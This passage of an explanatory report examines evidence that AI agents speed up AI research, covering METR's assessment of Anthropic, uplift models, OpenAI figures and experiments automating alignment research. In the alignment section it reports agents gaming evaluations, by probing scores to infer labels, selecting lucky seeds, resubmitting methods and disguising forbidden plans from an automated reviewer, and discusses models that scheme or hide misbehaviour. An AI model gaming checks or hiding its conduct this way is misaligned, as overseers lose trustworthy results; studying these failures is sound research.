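Anthropic also has a figure that doesn't depend on opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but doesn't say by how much. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026), METR's Thomas Kwa tries to work out what the figure implies for research.

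Kwa starts with a standard economic formula in which research needs both code and other work, such as thinking, planning and discussing results:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI (a different β from the one in the growth models). If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^β. Most of the people Kwa asked thought coding took about half of a researcher's time, so β is 0.5 and the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

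This formula assumes that researchers still spend half of their time coding. In fact they might code less, because other work has become the bottleneck, or code more, because coding now achieves so much. Which of these happens depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. For values of σ other than 1, Kwa uses two equations:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

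U is the researcher's uplift, g is how much more code an hour of coding produces, and M is the total rise in code, which is 8. If σ is 2, for example, the first equation becomes U = (g + 1)/2 and the second becomes 8 = g²/U, which together give a g of 4.8 and an uplift of 2.91. Kwa's results for other values of σ are similar.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
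|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so agents must have made each hour of coding far more productive for the total amount of code to rise eightfold. This frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour would explain the same rise.

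The effects cancel so closely only by coincidence, because the 8-fold rise in code is near e² (7.39), where small changes in σ around 1 make no difference. If code had risen 50-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.7 for a σ of 0.5 and 13.5 for a σ of 2. β matters much more. If coding had taken 30% of researchers' time, the first formula would give an uplift of 1.9, and at 70% it would give 4.3.

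Because of the eightfold rise in code, Kwa also thinks σ is at least 0.5. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, researchers would have had no reason to write more than twice as much code, however fast the agents. Even with a σ of 0.3, an eightfold rise would require a 114-fold speed-up in coding, with researchers spending 3.5% of their time on it.

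### Verbose code and code that hardly matters

The reasoning so far assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. Agents probably speed up low-stakes code more than the code a large training run depends on, so Kwa also models the two separately. If low-stakes code used to take 70% of coding time, and agents made it 14 times faster and the rest only 2.4 times faster, total code would still rise eightfold, but the uplift would be 2.4. For low-stakes shares between 30% and 90%, the uplift ranges from about 2.3 to 2.7.

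Agents may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. Kwa reanalysed the 2025 trial and estimated that developers wrote 1.83 times as much code per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Adjusting for this reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person to 4.4-fold, and the uplift in the two-part model to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that verbosity matters much more than this, because agents were already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025. Code per person was then 2.5 times the old level, and it later rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level.

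That reply doesn't cover working code that has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for diagramming the links between a project's tasks, and code that completely reworked a project's statistics for one check. People could easily write more and more such code as agents improve. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real rise is closer to 2.5-fold. Under Kwa's first formula, that would be an uplift of about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess.

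Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, and Kwa thinks that only very large discounts could bring it below 2. But halving the eightfold figure would bring the uplift down to 2, the square root of 4, and the central estimate for verbosity alone nearly halves it. On the other hand, Kwa assumes that AI gives no help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift before discounts would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. An uplift between 1.5 and 2.5 in the first half of 2026 seems more likely than the fourfold figure from the poll. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divide their time and having someone grade a sample of the new code for usefulness.

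### From faster researchers to faster research

Faster researchers still have to share the same experiment compute, so research as a whole speeds up by less than they do. To convert one kind of speed-up into the other, Kwa borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (rise in experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83 times as fast only if experiment compute also rises 2.83-fold. If compute stays the same, the second factor is 1, and the speed-up is 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the speed of research with the same compute would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5.

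The exponents are informed guesses. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labour, which would put the research speedup between 1.4 and 2.1 times, rather than at 1.77. Greenblatt also attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to better research, and the rest to larger training runs. If so, making research 1.77 times as fast would make overall AI progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

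Anthropic is more cautious still. It estimates in its system card that a fourfold uplift speeds up overall progress less than twofold, and that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If doubling the pace takes a 40-fold uplift, the exponent on labour in a formula like Greenblatt's would be about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Greenblatt is very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate and thinks that an uplift of about fivefold would be enough to double the pace. Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, so outsiders can't tell why the estimates differ.

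In Greenblatt's formula, the speed of research also depends heavily on compute. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by itself would make research about 1.6 times as fast, nearly as much as a 2.83-fold uplift would.

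## Evidence from inside AI companies

Estimating the pace of AI progress from researchers' uplift takes several uncertain steps. Another approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving, then estimate how much of any change in that rate is due to AI. Only the companies have the data for this, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its data.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

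A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered some unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its AI for free, mostly to analyse the data.

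METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is far from certain of this and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Progress over the past year therefore equals about two years at the old rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent rate on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15.

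METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the benchmarks in other ways. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 could be too low. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

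The finding also covers only one kind of ability. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and could often work out its own method when people supplied only a goal. But it was still much worse than skilled people at choosing the goals. Benchmarks mostly test the kind of work Claude does well, so AECI could rise quickly while Claude's research judgement improved slowly.

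### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right and the pace has risen 1.9-fold, it would have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, when the trend first steepened.

The most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic trained its models with more computing power. METR examined the company's data on training compute and is confident that faster compute growth isn't the cause. Compute was already growing quickly under the old trend, so only a much steeper rise could have doubled the pace. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. If capabilities rise with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling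 their pace means squaring that figure, to about 182-fold. Training compute would then have to grow about 61-fold a year if algorithms kept improving at the old rate.

A single very large training run could still cause a one-off jump. This was part of the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the earlier trend in the spring of 2026. Anthropic credited the jump to human research. In the model's system card, which Kwa quotes, it described the acceleration from AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling and "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". If the model was also much larger than its predecessors, progress might have returned to its old rate afterwards.

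Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that the newer, unreleased models don't, which makes this explanation less likely. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. There could still have been both a jump and faster progress afterwards. When dprkay redrew the chart, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. With so few models, it's hard to tell this apart from a steady speed-up of 1.9.

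In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist raises an objection that is harder to answer. The best models' scores on the ordinary index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that acceleration, because agents were too weak at the time. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning later.

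METR saw internal data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this conclusion, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Given the timing, nostalgebraist's explanation therefore remains plausible to outsiders, especially for late 2025, a period in which METR also thinks other factors were important.

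Industry-wide trends can mislead in a related way. Benjamin Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth moves towards tenfold even if neither company's growth speeds up. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it follows one company.

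### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies also use computing power for research. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain that, before the run that produces a named model, developers pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this research compute accounts for a large part of the acceleration METR credits to AI.

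If agents let researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a good reason to give those researchers more experiment compute. If labour and experiment compute rise by the same factor, and Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute are right, faster labour accounts for 55% of the resulting gain and extra compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to faster labour and 36% to extra compute.

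This argument concerns what Anthropic had reason to do and doesn't measure what it did. It also assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same however much a company uses. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". This one remark supports Tadepalli's basic point but can't confirm the percentages.

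The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic used more compute because agents had made it worth using, AI indirectly caused that part of the gain too. The direct and indirect gains differ in practice because a limit on experiment compute would restrict the indirect one. The split between them also affects how much faster the researchers must have become to explain the total gain.

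### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information and allowed METR to disclose that information had been redacted. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

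METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Publishing everything might therefore not end the disagreement, but it would let other researchers check whether 80% is a reasonable guess.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the unredacted report. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company.

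METR had found problems with an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in February 2026, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, mainly because evidence that appeared after the model's release showed it to be less capable, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see.

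Anthropic's August report was less definite in private than in public about how much Claude sped up research. Publicly, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code and made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

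The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI plausibly caused it. In early November the company said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thought METR's findings suggested that it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible description of Anthropic's estimate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

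Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out, so it had a financial reason to want investors to believe that its AI was improving quickly. But it also had reasons to understate the acceleration, since crossing its own threshold would bring scrutiny and strengthen the case for regulation. The August report did understate it. Anthropic's commercial interests are a good reason to want the evidence published, but it is hard to infer from them whether the true figure is above or below two.

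### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In the post about METR's findings, Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument has three steps:

1. Effective compute depends on algorithms as well as training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
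2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, and experiment compute also keeps growing at its old rate, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. That means a labour uplift of 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, maintaining it takes a larger uplift than reaching it did, perhaps tenfold.

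Like Greenblatt, Cotra means that researchers do everything faster, not that there are ten times as many of them. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models give them an uplift of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because earlier surveys found that people tend to overstate their own uplift, and the tenfold estimate depends heavily on how much labour contributes to research. The table shows the uplift needed for step 2 with different exponents on labour, including the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Greenblatt considers plausible.

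| Exponent on labour | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's central guess) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

All of these figures rest on the assumption that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. If Anthropic increased it in step with labour, as Tadepalli expects, labour would only need to rise by the same factor as the speed-up in algorithms. That would be two- to threefold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's estimate for the first half of 2026 was about 2.5. So METR's result is compatible with a tenfold uplift but doesn't require one.

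A tenfold uplift would also be a sudden change. In April, Greenblatt guessed in a Redwood Research post that the uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55. Reaching ten by October would have taken more than a sixfold rise in half a year. Greenblatt's guess may have been much too low, the true figure may be well below ten, or agents may have improved extraordinarily quickly. A combination of the first two seems most likely, since Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up in overall progress this year than METR found.

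### Whether the higher pace can sustain itself

A doubled pace does not by itself show self-sustaining acceleration. METR found one increase in pace, over a year in which AI companies kept adding chips. A self-sustaining loop would eventually make AECI rise faster and faster, and a year's worth of models is too little to show whether the pace is still increasing.

The Jones model shows how a large gain can fade. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. A company then introduces an agent that permanently triples its research effort, on top of the usual growth. Algorithms improve three times as fast at first, but the company reaches the harder problems sooner. A year later, progress is about 1.3 times as fast as it would have been without the agent, and it keeps slowing towards the old rate. The company needs a succession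 of better agents to keep up the higher pace.

Two figures from Anthropic's staff give a rough idea of how quickly the uplift from agents is growing. The median answer in March was fourfold, and an informal figure in the autumn was twelvefold. The recent trend would have added about 17 points to AECI over those seven months. Tripling the uplift over 17 points works out to about 7% per point, less than half of the 15% that the loop needs in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, total effort rises by only about 2% per point.

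Two differently worded surveys are weak evidence, and a point on Anthropic's scale may not equal a point on Epoch AI's. But the result would be above the threshold only if respondents were greatly underestimating how much their uplift has grown recently.

Cotra suggests that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up researchers more and researchers then improving AI faster. Cotra's third step helps to test this. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast as before, the old threefold yearly gain becomes nearly 16-fold. With a return to research of 1, research effort also has to grow nearly 16-fold a year to maintain that pace. Ordinary growth in staff and computing power triples research effort each year, so AI has to multiply it by about another 5.2.

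If labour's exponent is 0.5, the labour uplift has to grow by the square of that, or about 27-fold a year. Even if algorithms are improving only twice as fast as before, the uplift has to grow ninefold a year. The rise from fourfold to twelvefold in seven months equals only about 6.6-fold a year, so with these values progress would slow from its new pace instead of compounding.

If β were instead near zero for AI research in general, as it seemed to be in the NanoGPT speedrun, the doubled pace could continue without further uplift, and any further uplift would increase the pace. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Cotra's extrapolation therefore can't be ruled out, but a doubled pace and a twelvefold uplift aren't enough to support it.

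### OpenAI's figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports internal OpenAI data on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. The measure is perplexity, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure to compare their progress and set shared safety standards.

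*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own projects that the models hadn't seen. It found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

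AI assistance may have contributed, but a backlog of earlier research is a more ordinary explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that the break coincides with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in those two years. Once it had fixed the problem, it could apply the accumulated ideas together and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. If gw is right, the steep fall is partly catching up and should slow when the backlog runs out.

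The sevenfold figure also says little about how fast AI as a whole is improving. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out. Much of the 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in response and named this among the measure's features. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.)

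The discrepancy has now reversed. OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend, but its scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer output. A model could therefore become much better at predicting text without its benchmark scores improving as much.

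OpenAI has been more explicit about its plans for automating research than about its evidence. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. "Intern" is a loose standard. GPT-5.6 Sol's work on post-training Luna resembled an intern's job in some ways, since it saved researchers time on a project whose goal and most settings were already in place. Such help can be valuable, but it doesn't show that an agent can run a research project by itself.

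OpenAI's most striking figure is the 100-fold rise over six months in the share of research compute used by its internal coding agents. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, the agents now use a tenth of research compute, and another 100-fold rise would be impossible. The figure shows that OpenAI uses agents far more heavily than it did, but it doesn't measure what they achieve.

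### Google DeepMind and Chinese developers

There is much less public evidence about other companies. Google DeepMind's clearest figure is still the 1% cut in Gemini's training time that AlphaEvolve achieved in 2025, a measured result from one project. The share listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai gave Denain and Wu new evidence on how companies divide computing power between research and final training runs. This evidence helps estimate how much compute goes to experiments but doesn't show how much AI speeds up the research.

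Data from more companies would help test nostalgebraist's objection. If each company's models began improving faster soon after it scaled up reinforcement learning, regardless of how much its researchers used agents, AI assistance would be a less likely cause. If progress sped up most at the companies whose researchers relied most on agents, and training methods and experiment compute couldn't account for the difference, METR's explanation would be much stronger.

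## Whether agents can speed up alignment research

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, but this estimate covers capabilities, not safety. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers hope to hand much of this work to agents. Anthropic considers this increasingly important for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

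### The case for automating it

The argument has three steps:

1. Alignment research is short of skilled people. Researchers have more ideas they want to test than time to test them.
2. Agents can supply the missing labour in proportion to computing power. Training a new human researcher takes years, while a company can start another copy of an agent as soon as it has the chips.
3. People can check work that they couldn't have produced, because recognising a good idea is often easier than having one.

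In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that people might never solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, but might not have to. They could instead build a "minimum viable product", an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to help align the next one. Leike acknowledged that such a system could probably also do ordinary machine-learning research, and so might speed up capabilities more than alignment, but expected AI to take over that research anyway.

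In July 2023 OpenAI made automating alignment research a company goal. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes a new team led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. They planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability, use it to solve the remaining alignment problems, and finish within four years. Leike has since moved to Anthropic, which has published the main experiments on the idea.

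In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that building an AI that safely matches the best human alignment researchers can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the researcher. His main worry is that if AI labour drives capabilities while safety still depends on slow and scarce people, those people will probably run out of time.

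Few people dispute the first two steps. Most of the disagreement is about the third, because agents can produce a great deal of alignment research that nobody knows how to check.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

One way around the checking problem is to choose a question with a numerical answer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a small version of a problem people may face later, which is how to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model plays the part of the human supervisor. It labels training examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chatbot replies, and makes many mistakes. The agents have to find a way to train a stronger model on those labels so that it does as well as if the labels had been correct. Their score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

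PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student trained on the teacher's labels that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, including the computing power for training.

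The agents started from the researchers' code and put in far more hours, so the comparison wasn't even. They made much more progress, but they may not have been cheaper. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human experts in a later study, their time cost about $17,000, which is similar to what the agents cost.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked and see the score each time, so some changed a single answer and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. Others trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see if it worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was as low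 as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

Because the agents could see their scores on the test data, the 0.97 they reached with small models probably overstates how well their methods work, and results on new problems are better evidence. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they adapted the method badly, and they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgements.

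### Fixing ten known problems

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could find training methods that fix misbehaviour in a small open model. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that already have public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a method. Each method got about half an hour of training on one Nvidia H200 chip. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the system rejected methods that clearly made the small model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

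Each method is tested on three to five benchmarks, and each test measures how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one the method closes. The method's score is the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 30%, not the 50% that an ordinary average would give. A method that closed none of the gap on even one benchmark would score zero. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in the version on Anthropic's website, reports that the best methods scored between 26% for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking.

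For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours.

The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved safety and passed the capability check, so the agents had little to beat on those. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude only that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine. At about $4 an hour per agent, a full run by five agents costs less than $1,000, excluding the cost of chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200.

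Giving the newer agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, but agents in the earlier weak-to-strong experiment did much better when people assigned each one a different research direction. The newer agents used a stronger model and began by surveying published research, which may explain the difference. Because of that survey, they weren't independent of human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the same published approach.

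These fixes transferred better than the weak-to-strong methods. For all ten problems, the top method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never worked on, and the gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The fixed models also behaved better in nearly all tests with Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model in tempting situations over several turns of conversation. Using several benchmarks seems to have helped, since methods that agents developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise.

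Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But the model that confirmed the cases was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have missed any trick it didn't recognise as cheating.

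The test most relevant to AI companies used a model much closer to a real product. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received only part of its alignment training. Sonnet's best attempt used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

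This result is impressive, and it came from a weaker model helping to align a stronger one, as Leike's plan requires. But Sonnet worked to improve results on the same kind of Petri audit that was then used to grade its work, and the audit covered only the ten chosen problems. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Lindsey (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

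### The measurement problem

Both experiments had a score for agents to raise. Capabilities research usually has one, but a lot of alignment research doesn't, so agents may speed up capabilities more. Alan Chan's group adds that AI systems might hide their misbehaviour, which would make it hard to tell whether safety was improving. Nobody can safely test whether a model would seize power by giving it a real opportunity, whereas a developer can check whether it writes good code by running the code.

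Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automating alignment research could lead to disaster even if the agents were honest. Before releasing a model, its developer needs a sound estimate of how likely it is to be scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. The evidence comes from indirect tests, and someone has to judge what the results imply about a more capable model in the real world. People make systematic errors in such judgements. If they train agents by rewarding research that looks right to them, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, leaving the ones people miss.

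Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each double the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The overall chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times as high. Agents running on the same model are especially likely to share such assumptions, and they could write hundreds of papers instead of ten.

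Other sciences make errors like these too, but later experiments usually expose them. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether" after measurements contradicted it and a better theory then replaced it. In alignment, researchers might discover the error when a dangerous model is released.

Leike replies in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that researchers can already measure progress in many areas. PGR measures how well weak models can supervise strong ones, automated audits measure how well a finished model behaves, and automated attacks measure how well developers could contain a misbehaving one. Leike says that decisions requiring research taste take up a very small part of alignment researchers' time. Agents could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments. But Leike admits that Anthropic made little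 progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite working on them for much of the year.

Carlsmith replies that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people have a good record of judging whether an experiment is sound and a hypothesis fits the data, even though the results don't reduce to one number. Conceptual research is the hardest part to evaluate, where people have to rely on thinking a question through, as in philosophy. Difficulties with evaluation also slow the automation of capabilities research and other valuable work, so companies have a commercial reason to overcome them. Carlsmith concedes that they might do so too late, after capabilities have taken off.

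These replies narrow the objection but don't remove it. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, points out that running alignment experiments takes almost the same skills as capabilities research, so agents will learn to do it without any special effort. Deciding what to measure is often the hardest part, and agents have no clear signal to learn it from. Agents could even do harm if the measure is poor, because a model trained to score well on it might turn out less aligned than one trained according to people's best guess. Wen and colleagues also expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. People who want to help might therefore achieve more by building better measures than better agents.

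### When model generations get shorter

Alignment research can speed up and still fall behind. Suppose that a company builds a new generation of models every six months and that its alignment team works on each one for the whole six months. If the gap falls to three months, the team has half as long:

alignment work per generation = speed of alignment work × time between generations

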